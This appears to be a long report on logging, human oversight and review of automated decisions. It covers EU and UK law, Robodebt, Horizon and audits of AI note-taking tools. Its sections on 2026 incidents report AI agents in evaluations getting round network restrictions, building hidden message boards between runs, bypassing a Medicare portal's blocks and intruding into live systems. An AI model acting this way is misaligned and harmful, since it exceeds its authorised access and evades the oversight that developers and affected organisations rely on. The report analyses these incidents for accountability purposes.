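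A general description of a model cannot meet this standard, because it does not cover what the model did with one person's data. The company needs some record of the case. It also needs the original model to show how different data would have changed the result, but in the Ellis case the supplier has already replaced that model.

How far *SCHUFA* extends beyond scores is uncertain. The panel relied on the form at least as heavily as a lender relies on a score. But the Court ruled on a calculated probability, whereas the form was a text that a social worker had read and could correct. If her three minutes of reading count as a human contribution, the form is not solely automated and Article 22 does not cover it. The closed waiting-list entry is a clearer candidate for Article 22, since no person took part in that decision.

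In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines the test differently. Under rules in force since February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (automated processing used to evaluate a person). Ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

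The UK now permits solely automated decisions more freely than the EU does. An organisation that makes one must inform the person, and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health data, which a care assessment will almost always contain.

Under the *SCHUFA* test, the first organisation in a chain can be responsible for an output on which a later one relies. UK courts may take the judgment into account but do not have to follow it, and the wording of the UK test focuses on the point of decision. The council would argue that three managers discussed Mrs Ellis's case and were free to support her. Her lawyer could reply that people who saw only an AI summary had little to contribute. The statute does not settle the argument, because it does not specify whether the people involved must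 have access to the source.

### An appeal in month nine

This timeline assumes that the postponed duties apply and that both the assessment system and the agent are high-risk. The council keeps each log only for the minimum period of six months. The Act does not specify when that period begins, so the timeline counts it from the event recorded in each log.

| Date | Event | What remains of this case |
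|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2028 | The provider puts the assessment system on the market | |
| 3 February 2028 | The social worker visits, and the system fills in the form | Audio, transcript, form, system log |
| 4 March 2028 | The council deletes the audio and transcript after 30 days | Form, system log |
| 20 March 2028 | The panel refuses support, and the agent closes the entries | Form, letter, system log, agent log |
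| 3 August 2028 | The council deletes the system log | Form, letter, agent log |
| 20 September 2028 | The council deletes the agent log | Form, letter |
| 20 December 2028 | The appeal arrives | Form, letter |

The provider must keep the technical documentation until 10 January 2038, just over nine years after the day of the appeal. The documentation may describe how the provider tested the system and what errors to expect, but it contains nothing about the visit on 3 February. The appeals officer has no right to see it.

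Six months is a minimum, and several rules can lengthen the period. It must be appropriate to the system's intended purpose, so a lawyer could argue that six months is too short if people have longer than that to challenge the system's decisions, although the Act does not mention appeal periods. Other EU or national laws can set a different period. Banks and other financial institutions keep their logs with the documentation that financial services law requires. Police who use biometric identification on recorded material must document each use in the police file. California similarly requires police forces to keep the first draft of a report drafted with AI for as long as the final report.

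An affected person can sometimes stop the deletion. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, someone who needs data for a legal claim can require the controller to keep it with restricted use, even if the controller no longer needs it. Mrs Ellis would have had from the refusal on 20 March until 3 August to make that request for the system log, but a request after the refusal would have been too late to save the audio. Article 26 of the AI Act requires the council to tell her that it uses a high-risk system, but not that a log exists or when it will be deleted.

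Both retention duties require each party to keep only the logs under its control. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports that a workshop of thirty experts noted that another company may hold the logs an overseer needs. That company could be the supplier of the underlying language model, which may be neither the provider nor the deployer of the high-risk system. Logs that the council controls can also be hard to use. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that mid-sized companies often have a retention policy but no proof that it covers their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. IAPP presents this as a practitioner's impression and gives no figures.

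Even if a log is kept, it may show only that someone approved something. Phiri (2026), in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a Commission-hosted website, gives the example of a doctor who overrides an AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital can probably show that the override took place, but it may be unable to show what the doctor saw, which version of the model produced the recommendation, or whether there was still time to intervene. Another participant, Royce Priem, adds that some of these facts exist only at the moment of decision and nobody can reconstruct them afterwards. These are personal opinions, and Phiri promotes a framework for keeping such records, but the distinction between approval and oversight fits the social worker's three minutes well.

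*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that Article 12 already calls for logs of more than system events when people and AI work together. It says logs should also record when authority passes from one party to another, where a person checked the work, and who owned the final decision. This reading fits Article 12's aim of making a system's operation traceable, but the Act's wording supports it less. The requirement that logs identify the people who verify a result applies only to remote biometric identification, which suggests that lawmakers did not mean it to apply everywhere.

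### The duty to keep and the duty to delete

Longer retention would conflict with the GDPR's storage limitation principle, which prohibits organisations from keeping identifiable data for longer than their purpose requires. Jenkins and colleagues describe the result as a paradox. An organisation cannot investigate a medical agent's mistake without a record, but the record may contain intimate details about the patient, and the organisation or someone else may later use it for another purpose. The AI Act similarly allows regulators to request only strictly necessary data and requires them to delete it when they no longer need it.

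However, deleting the audio affects Mrs Ellis more than the council, because the form that remains is the council's version of the conversation. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected, but an error in a summary is hard to prove without the recording. In England, people normally have 12 months to complain about adult social care, far longer than the councils keep recordings.

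The storage limitation principle does not itself prescribe a number of days. If one purpose of a recording is to let people challenge the resulting decision, the council can justify keeping it until the time for a challenge has passed. But most people never appeal, so the council would be keeping recordings of many intimate conversations for the sake of a few. As a compromise, the council could keep every recording until the decision and then only those from cases in which it refused something. Jenkins and colleagues propose retention rules that separate routine data from evidence, restricted access, and logs that reveal less personal information.

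A court may have to choose between preserving records for a lawsuit and letting them be deleted to protect privacy. On 13 May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to delete and data that privacy laws might have required it to erase. The New York Times and other publishers had sued OpenAI over copyright, and they argued that deleted chats might show people using ChatGPT to get round their paywalls. OpenAI, which normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, objected that the order broke its privacy commitments to people who had nothing to do with the dispute.

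The district judge upheld the order in June. OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025 after the two sides reached an agreement, but the company had to keep what it had already saved for the case.

The publishers had a reasonable point, since nobody could know in advance which chats would matter and a deleted chat could never become evidence. But the court protected that evidence by suspending deletion of a huge number of private conversations. The order also could not bring back chats that OpenAI had already deleted. If Mrs Ellis went to court in December, the court could similarly order the council to keep everything it had, but by then that would be only the form and the letter.

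### Rules for systems and the behaviour of agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act fits agents poorly because it is based on three assumptions: that a system's limits are clear when someone starts to use it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that it is possible to tell who is responsible for what. An agent that plans its own steps and uses other companies' tools can make all three assumptions false.

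They make the same criticism of Article 14, which in their view assumes that a person can follow a system's behaviour as it happens and then halt or reverse it. An automatic shutdown needs a trigger, and designers cannot specify triggers for situations they did not foresee. Reversal needs a safe earlier state to return to, which does not exist once an agent has posted a letter. The provider of an agent may also know too little about another company's model to help users interpret what the agent does.

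Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the system's autonomy. This seems to bar a provider from selling an agent for high-risk purposes if nobody can follow or halt it, so a defender of the Act could argue that the article works as intended here. But the requirement covers only high-risk systems, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that agents do not necessarily count as high-risk. A supplier could market the agent in the Ellis case as an office assistant that sends letters and closes open entries. The Omnibus lists "Agentic AI" among the technologies for which certification bodies can seek approval, but the list concerns who may assess an agent, not how a person should oversee one.

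Jenkins and colleagues accept much of the diagnosis but do not think accountability for agents has to start from nothing. They argue that the duties already exist, but that lawmakers attached them to particular roles and sectors, while an agent's work crosses both. They want organisations to establish who controls each decision in a workflow, who holds the evidence about it, and when the duty to monitor or intervene passes from one party to the next. The council, for example, would have had to decide in advance whether the panel or the manager who wrote the instruction had to check what the agent closed. Jenkins and colleagues present this approach as a direction for research and have not tested it.

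Organisations could also automate part of the supervision. In the discussion that Phiri began, Remy Wehrung expects them to use further AI agents to record the context of each decision and check whether a person could still have intervened, because people cannot examine every case. Mototsugu Shiraki agrees that such monitoring will grow, but objects that it can only verify that a review took place and cannot supply the reviewer's reasons if nobody recorded them at the time.

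## Cases in which review came too late

In most of the cases below, somebody already held evidence of the problem in a supplier's error log, an old payslip or a stored transcript. The people who could have acted on it either never saw it or chose not to act, so keeping records for longer would not have prevented these failures.

The first two cases are Robodebt, an Australian scheme that applied a simple calculation to income figures, and Horizon, an accounting system for post offices in the United Kingdom. Neither involved modern AI. They come first because official inquiries have spent years establishing who knew what, and nobody has yet investigated an AI agent so thoroughly.

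### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, dates the pilot to April 2015. The debts went back to the financial year 2010–11, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's financial regulator.

The scheme compared the income that people had reported while on benefits with figures from the tax office. Entitlement depended on what someone earned in each fortnight, but the tax figure covered a longer period, so the scheme spread it evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging. Suppose a man earns $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other half. He truthfully reports no income for those 13 fortnights. His income for the year is $26,000, which averages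 $1,000 a fortnight. The scheme therefore counts him as earning $1,000 in every fortnight he was out of work, and he appears to owe money.

His payslips would refute this, since they show when he earned the money. But a letter that arrived in late 2016 could concern wages from about six years earlier. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the letters did not explain how the department had calculated the debt, and for some periods they gave no telephone number. They told recipients to check the tax office's information and submit payslips and bank statements online. The inquiry heard that Centrelink, the government's benefits service, refused to review a debt without these documents. A missing payslip therefore counted against the recipient, although the department was relying on an average.

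Payslips could correct only individual debts. People inside the government had legal evidence against the scheme as a whole from an early stage, and the Royal Commission examined how they set aside concerns about legality while they designed the scheme and Cabinet adopted it. Public criticism was also heavy by the end of 2016, but the department kept raising debts from averages alone until November 2019, around the time the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful. Ministers and officials had the power to stop the scheme but let it run for more than four years, even though some recipients, who could not stop it themselves, had worked out what was wrong.

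The Robodebt scheme wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt victims action royal commission report* (2023), and a 2020 settlement came to $1.2 billion. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a government statement, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. It blames the previous government in openly political terms, so 381,000 is the safer figure for people who had money wrongly taken.

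The Royal Commission had so little direct evidence of what had happened that it had to reconstruct events from emails, briefs and other documents. It could do so because officials had left a trail of correspondence. When software makes more of the choices, there may be less of this incidental writing to find.

The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme* lists recommendations including a body with the power to monitor automated decisions and the return of a six-year limit on recovering debts. The limit would protect people from the oldest claims, but someone could still have to account for wages from five years ago. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Centrelink, reports that the government accepted all of the inquiry's recommendations, some only in principle.

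### Horizon

The Post Office's Horizon software recorded the transactions at each branch and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the branch held less, the subpostmaster who ran it had to make up the difference. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), the software had no function for disputing a wrong figure, so subpostmasters could only call a telephone helpline. The Post Office treated a shortfall as an undisputed debt even if the subpostmaster had challenged it through the helpline. Subpostmasters had to prove that a loss was not their responsibility.

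Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, held most of the evidence the subpostmasters needed. It had a record of every keystroke in a branch, reports on individual faults, and a log of known errors. It could also change a branch's data without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which came out only in High Court litigation that ended in 2019. When someone outside a branch can change its data, the data alone cannot show that a shortfall began there.

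The contract gave the Post Office a right to any information about Horizon that Fujitsu held, including this material. Some of the defendants asked for the keystroke data. The Court of Appeal knew of no case before the High Court litigation in which the Post Office had disclosed the fault reports or the error log. Defendants had no obvious way of learning that these documents existed, so they would have struggled to ask for them by name.

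Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), concluded in the first volume of its report that some Fujitsu employees had discovered that Horizon could show false losses before the roll-out began in about September 1999. He also found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known this. Internal Post Office documents that the High Court examined show that some staff blamed Horizon for at least some of the discrepancies as early as November 2000. A Fujitsu fault report from April 2001 recorded "phantom sales" at several branches. Fujitsu and the Post Office could have compared many branches, whereas a subpostmaster could see only one.

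From 2000 until the autumn of 2013, the Post Office prosecuted people in England and Wales based on Horizon data. Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office disclosure lessons from a national scandal* (2024) estimates that it prosecuted 736 people in all.

An internal report of August 2010 gives one reason why no independent review took place sooner. Rod Ismay, the Post Office's head of product and branch accounting, wrote that Horizon was robust and considered a review only as a way to reassure others. He warned that "any investigation would need to be disclosed in court", and that if the Post Office appeared to doubt its own system, it would have to stop all its prosecutions and past convictions would come into question. Ismay expressed confidence in Horizon throughout, so the report does not prove that he knew of the errors, but it does show that the Post Office had a strong interest in not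 finding out about them. The Post Office had the power to act and could have obtained the knowledge, but it lacked what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions, which more logging could not have supplied.

The Post Office appointed outside reviewers in July 2012. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Disclosure note in relation to the context for ‘The Clarke Advice’*, a lawyer advised the Post Office a year later that it had to tell defendants about bugs in Horizon wherever the legal test for disclosure was met. The Post Office then had past convictions checked, but only those from 1 January 2010 onwards. Those involved believed that the known bugs affected only the newer, online version of Horizon, which no branch had used before that date. The checks did not help people convicted under the older version, although Fujitsu had known of problems with it for more than a decade.

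On 23 April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it. Three of the appellants had died before the hearing. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reports that over 14,000 claimants had received about £1.731 billion by 30 September 2026. Some claimants still lack evidence, and the government has had to set up an independent review for people who were told they had too little to qualify for a fixed payment.

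The question of who knew what is still partly open. Williams left the detailed evidence on this to a later volume, which had not appeared by the end of November 2026. The law also bars him from deciding whether anyone is liable. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that the police were then concentrating on 15 suspects and did not expect to have files ready for prosecutors before late 2027.

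### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got round network restrictions, exchanged messages between runs that were supposed to stay separate, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No person directed the individual steps. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a brief from a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly, report that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July.

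A record of odd traffic shows that something crossed a boundary, but it may not show which agents were responsible, whether several of them were cooperating, or whether the system at the other end belonged to another company. To find out, someone may have to compare the record with the agents' transcripts and with records of other runs, which a different team may hold. For the timing condition described earlier, detection therefore has to include understanding the signal, because an engineer who doesn't know what it means can't start deciding what to do about it.

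The May traffic was a warning as well as evidence, because the intrusion into Hugging Face's live systems did not happen until July. If anyone had connected the signs in May or June, OpenAI might have been able to prevent the later harm entirely.

OpenAI first tried to fix the problem by rebuilding the service the agents had been using and wiping their message board, but the agents built another board within days of the evaluations restarting. The fix removed one means of communication without addressing whatever had led the agents to create it. Wiping a board can also destroy evidence unless someone copies it first.

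### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened files it had no permission to see on Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent found another way in.

The timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November after a senator asked for them. All times are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

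| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent enters the portal (18 June in the United States) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's security staff find the email |
| 15 September, 6 pm | Services Australia takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |

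The portal stayed online for 88 days after the intrusion. OpenAI took 54 days to find the incident and another 29 to report it. Services Australia then took five and a half days to read the email, confirm the weakness and act.

The first period was the longest, but it is also the hardest to criticise. OpenAI found the incident by reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, which it could do only because it had kept records of them. Services Australia also had logs, and after the email arrived, its staff checked them for anything the agent had done that OpenAI had not mentioned. Because these logs were separate, the agency did not have to take OpenAI's account on trust, which is one argument for independent logs. Each organisation had held part of the evidence since June, but Services Australia did not know there was anything to look for until OpenAI told it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI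 agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced an investigation that would also cover why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Checking first has some merit, because a company that reviews billions of runs could flood other organisations with false alarms, and a vague warning may give them nothing to act on. But Services Australia still spent two days validating the weakness itself, and it took the portal offline the same day it confirmed the problem. A short notice in mid-August would probably have let it do so about four weeks earlier. During those weeks, anyone else who found the weakness could have used it.

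Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in October that OpenAI should have informed those affected much sooner, even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

The choice of recipient caused a shorter delay than the decision to wait, but one that was easier to avoid. OpenAI wrote to a mailbox where members of the public report security flaws, and nobody at Services Australia noticed the message for almost 36 hours. OpenAI had already missed a better opportunity to tell the government. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September and did not mention the incident,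 although his company had known about it for about three weeks.

Services Australia was also slow to pass on the news. Its staff rated the incident as low in impact and briefed the minister's advisers on 17 September, at a meeting described in the emails as a regular catch-up. The government's AI Safety Institute heard about it only two days later, after someone in the minister's office had asked whether it knew. The rating fairly described the damage to the data but was a poor guide to who needed to know, because an agent breaking into a government website matters to an AI safety body even if it takes nothing of value. Still, the portal had been offline since 15 September, so telling the prime minister's office earlier would have helped the government answer for the incident more than it would have limited the harm.

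The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Marles called the impact relatively minor. The minister responsible asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site.

In September a member of the minister's staff noted press reports of new deadlines at OpenAI, which would make an incident public within six business days if it was "ready for disclosure" and within 12 if it needed a minor investigation. OpenAI had taken about 20 business days to notify Services Australia. The new deadlines might not have shortened that delay, since they apply to publication and OpenAI itself judges when an incident is ready. In October the Australian government was considering a legal duty to report AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. Such a duty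 would need to specify when the reporting period starts and who must receive the report.

### Anthropic's stored transcripts

After OpenAI disclosed its incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of evaluations of its models. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment run by another company and gained unauthorised access to organisations' live systems.

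As with the deleted chats in the OpenAI lawsuit, nobody could have predicted what question people would later need the transcripts to answer. A summary of each evaluation's result would probably have been useless for the search, because a summary includes what its author thinks is important at the time, usually whether the model completed the task. Anthropic could ask the new question because it had the transcripts.

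Although the transcripts had been kept, Anthropic did not search them for intrusions until another company's trouble gave it a reason to look. The search also depended on Anthropic being willing to examine its own models and publish what it found. An outsider who suspected an intrusion could not have run the search.

Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have AI models help it review around 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. A council could not afford a comparable search, though it has far less data to search. The cost is also a reason to decide early how to index and link records, since each search through unlinked records has to start from scratch.

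### The cases compared

| Case | Evidence existed | Evidence reached someone able to act | Delay | Harm reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Concerns about legality while the government was designing the scheme, by 2015 | Officials from the start; the Federal Court in late 2019 | More than four years until the court's finding | Partly: money, but not the years people spent contesting debts |
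| Horizon | Fujitsu staff knew of false losses before September 1999 | Some Post Office staff by November 2000; the High Court by 2019 | About 20 years until the court's finding | Partly: convictions and money, but not imprisonment, illness or deaths |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Unauthorised traffic in May 2026 | OpenAI, after an audit in July 2026 | About two months | Systems can be rebuilt, but the intrusion cannot be undone |
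| Medicare portal | Records of the run on 19 June 2026 | OpenAI by 12 August; Services Australia on 11 September | 54 days to OpenAI, 84 to Services Australia | Mostly, as far as the investigations show |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Transcripts from the time of each run | Anthropic, when it searched them after OpenAI's disclosure | From each run until the search | The access cannot be undone |

The length of each delay depends on who counts as able to act. In August, OpenAI could restrain its own agents, but only Services Australia could close the Australian portal. In the Horizon case, the Post Office could have stopped prosecuting as soon as its own staff suspected the software. By that measure, the delay in reaching someone able to act was about a year instead of 20. The remaining time passed because the Post Office resisted the evidence.

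The two older cases therefore need a different remedy from the agent incidents. Faster reporting would have done little for subpostmasters or welfare recipients as long as the reports went to the organisation that denied the problem. They needed an outside body that could compel disclosure and overrule a decision, and the courts eventually did both. In the agent incidents, OpenAI's engineers and Services Australia's security staff acted within days or weeks once they understood what had happened. A shared identifier, a named contact or an earlier message could have prevented much of the delay. Mrs Ellis might need both remedies, because the council that refused her also holds the only records of its refusal.

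### Why these cases cannot show how often review fails

People know about these cases because something went badly wrong. When a reviewer catches an error in time, there is usually no inquiry, court case or news report, so readers cannot tell from a collection of failures how many reviews succeed. Failures alone also cannot prove which features of a process cause failure. Suppliers hold the logs in many processes that work well, so no one can tell from Horizon alone how much that arrangement raises the risk. Researchers would have to compare processes with and without it, including those in which nothing went wrong.

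The large numbers in the agent cases don't provide a rate either. Four incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 35,000, but the true proportion could be higher, because a search misses incidents that its method can't detect. The proportion also depends on how many of the evaluations made such an incident possible. To use an invented figure, if only 1,000 of the transcripts came from tests in which a model had any route to the internet, the rate among those would be one in 250.

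The number of known incidents also depends on which developers look for them. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents, while Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found none involving that country's government websites. The difference might come from the models, the tests they were given, or the depth of the two searches. According to Mynavi News, Google acknowledged in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems without permission during a safety test in May, and Meta had reported an intrusion by one of its models. A developer that kept no transcripts would have nothing to report and might look safer than these companies.

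Even an official inquiry may not establish how many people were harmed. In July 2025 Williams called this almost impossible for Horizon, and put the number of eligible claimants at about 10,000. Fifteen months later more than 14,000 had received money.

The size of a failure also affects whether it comes to light. Robodebt and Horizon became public scandals because the same fault hit thousands of people, who could find each other, get the attention of journalists and politicians, and go to court together. The error in Mrs Ellis's form concerns one person. If a thousand assessments each contained a different error of this kind, each applicant would have a separate and rather weak complaint, and quite possibly nobody would ever count the errors.

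## Field studies and audits of notes written by AI

To count errors like the one in Mrs Ellis's form, someone has to compare finished notes with what people said, or at least ask the staff who heard it. Researchers and auditors have done some of this in social care and medicine, where many professionals now let software write up their conversations.

### How speech becomes a record

In CELCIS's webinar on children's services, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Stephen Morgan, who directs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, Scotland, compared his council's tool to a Dictaphone and a typist. The comparison suits the early steps, in which software turns sound into text, but a tool that also summarises has to select which sentences matter, which a typist does not do. Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies* presents an article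 that likens such a tool to another clinician in the room, who makes selections and imports assumptions.

| Step | What happens | What can get lost | What can appear without a basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | A phone records the visit | Gestures, the state of the home, remarks at the door | Nothing, but noise can make words ambiguous |
| Transcript | Software turns the sound into text | Tone, quiet speech, a short word such as "not" | Plausible words in place of noise or silence |
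| Summary | A language model selects and rewrites the main points | Conditions and doubts | Events or symptoms that nobody mentioned |
| Template | The model sorts the points under the form's headings | Anything that fits no heading | An answer under a heading that nobody discussed |
| Human edit | The social worker corrects the text | Accurate details that the editor thinks unimportant | The editor's own mistaken memories |
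| Filing | The social worker copies the text into the case system | The link to the recording and any sign of which words the AI wrote | The impression that the social worker wrote all of it |

Some fabricated text results from a deliberate design choice. In *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”* (Hilborne, 2026), Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE explains that some tools use a language model to fill gaps where the audio is poor or contains long silences. This makes the text more plausible but also makes fabrication more likely. Long silences are not unusual on care visits, since people stop to think or become upset.

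Mrs Ellis's form could have been wrong without containing any invented details. Suppose the transcript was perfect and the summary read "manages washing and dressing on good days, with items set out by her daughter". If the template then had a field for level of independence, "independent" would be a defensible label for someone who washes herself, but the record would omit her daughter's help. Each version follows reasonably from the one before, but the last would mislead the panel.

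A fluent summary gives its reader few clues to such losses. Abbreviations and question marks in a hurried handwritten note show where it has gaps, but a language model writes just as smoothly when it guesses as when the speech was clear. The panel has no memory of the visit, so it can only check whether the form contradicts itself or another document, and that check does not catch omissions.

Deleted audio can also cause trouble in court. Lefley gives the example of a care case in which a social worker's record mentions suicidal thoughts and the parent replies, "I didn't say that". The court would have no recording to settle the matter. She also points out that people could falsely claim a record is wrong, knowing that nobody can disprove it, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

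### What social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute

The Ada Lovelace Institute published *Scribe and Prejudice*, its study of these tools in social work, in February 2026. The research covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland and ran from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation concerned with adult social care. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, told the CELCIS webinar that his team held 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used the tools. The rest were with senior managers and with experts from industry and universities.

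Most interviewees said the tools saved time. Some had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. Several described changes in their lives, such as working normal hours for the first time in years. They also felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to look at a laptop.

Even enthusiasts had seen errors. BASW's *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies* describes the most serious example, in which a tool recorded signs of suicidal thoughts although, according to the social worker, the client had "at no point" talked about suicide. The social worker found the passage and removed it before the record entered the council's system. Other interviewees reported wrong names, and notes that focused on the weather or a pet when the conversation was really about a child's distress at the parents' arguments. One called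 the tool's way of referring to children "horrific" and spent a long time correcting it.

The social workers had different ideas of what a human in the loop meant, and so they checked the text differently. Some compared every line with their memory of the conversation and saved no time. Others spent two minutes looking for glaring errors and then pasted the text into the council's system.

None of the interviewees reported errors in their own records, but several were worried about errors they had seen in colleagues' work. The simpler explanation is that people cannot report errors they miss, though the interviewees may have been unusually careful. Because missed errors go unreported, the study cannot show how often wrong statements remain in files, though it does show that serious errors happen and that checking varies. Interviews also cannot establish whether AI notes are worse than the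 notes they replace. The Local Government Association's *Kingston Council* says that social workers traditionally took minimal notes during visits, to keep their attention on the person. Those notes must have left out a good deal too. Parker accepts that a tool used responsibly might match or improve on a busy social worker's own notes.

Bruff said councils' evaluations tended to concentrate on efficiency rather than the quality of records, partly because councils buy the tools to cope with a shortage of staff. In November 2026, the British government issued its first national guidance on AI in social care. The Department of Health and Social Care's announcement, *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), cited a pilot in Swindon in which the average time to write up an assessment fell from four hours to an hour and a half, and the assessment conversation shrank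 from 90 minutes to 30. The announcement gives no figures for accuracy.

The announcement pays too little attention to the shorter conversations. Stephen Morgan said that manual note-taking used up 30 to 40 per cent of some complex meetings. At that rate, ending it would cut a 90-minute conversation to about an hour, not half an hour. Swindon's visits may have differed from the meetings Morgan described, or staff may have asked fewer questions, in which case the record could lack information because it never came up in the conversation.

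By the same figures, social workers would probably have time for a proper check. A social worker who listened to the whole 30-minute recording while reading the form would still save two hours on the write-up. Parker argues that employers should protect some of the saved time for checking instead of treating it as an efficiency gain.

### The Ontario audit

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) has evidence the interviews could not provide, from notes compared with known recordings. The province's procurement agency, Supply Ontario, wanted a list of approved suppliers of AI scribes, the medical version of these tools. It gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations and asked for the unedited notes. Medical professionals then assessed whether the notes were accurate and complete.

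All 20 suppliers that Supply Ontario approved had produced at least one inaccuracy. Some made more than one type of error, so the numbers below add up to more than 20.

| Error in the notes | Suppliers, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Left out key details of the patient's mental health in at least one test | 17 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 |
| Fabricated information or suggested treatment nobody had mentioned | 9 |
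| Left out key mental health details in both tests | 6 |

Some fabrications looked like the results of a careful examination. One note included "no masses found", although nobody in the recording had discussed this. A doctor who later read the note might not check for masses as a result.

The suppliers won approval because accuracy was worth only 20 of 530 points, or about 4 per cent, compared with 159 points for a supplier's presence in Ontario. The approved suppliers scored an average of 12 out of 20 for accuracy. Accuracy had no minimum score, so a supplier could have scored zero on it and still passed the overall threshold of 371 points. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future but rejected the recommendation to give accuracy and security more weight, arguing that its mandatory and technical criteria together already covered them adequately.

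Two recordings per supplier are far too few to estimate an error rate, and they may have been harder or easier than an ordinary appointment. According to the audit, the suppliers produced their notes offline, so they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result, which would have made their products look better than they were. They did sign a statement that they had not edited the notes.

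The test also did not include a doctor's review of the notes. Under provincial guidelines, doctors were supposed to review them, but the scribes had no feature that required doctors to confirm they had done so. Supply Ontario promised only to explore with suppliers whether future contracts could require such a confirmation, which a doctor could still give without reading the note.

Spokespeople for two Ontario ministries replied that doctors must review the notes, and that officials had received no reports of patient harm linked to the roughly 5,000 physicians using scribes, according to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*. Doctors interviewed by JMIR, a publisher of medical research, also called the tools accurate when a physician reviews the notes. These are fair objections to treating the audit as a measure of what ends up in patients' files, but they don't show that the review works,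 because a patient who takes the wrong drug or never gets a test may not know that a note was to blame, and the audit did not compare final notes with real consultations.

A minister made the weaker defence that the errors had arisen only in testing and that the software was not in operational use, the Canadian broadcaster CJME reports. He also said that doctors who used scribes were saving five to seven hours a week. The auditor general, Shelley Spence, pointed out that her own doctor had used a scribe during her appointment.

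Patients sometimes catch errors that doctors miss. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* reports that patients in England told the advocacy body Healthwatch about errors in their records. One scan had found "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage associated with multiple sclerosis, but the AI transcription tool recorded that the patient had demyelination. The patient could catch this error only by seeing the note.

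### A bias that no single note reveals

A reviewer who remembered a conversation perfectly could still miss a consistent slant in how a model describes people. *Evaluating gender bias* (Rickman, 2025) tested for this without recordings. Sam Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, took the real care records of 617 older people from a London local authority and made a second version of each with the gender swapped. Language models then summarised both versions. Because the care needs were identical, a consistent difference between the summaries had to come from how the model treated gender.

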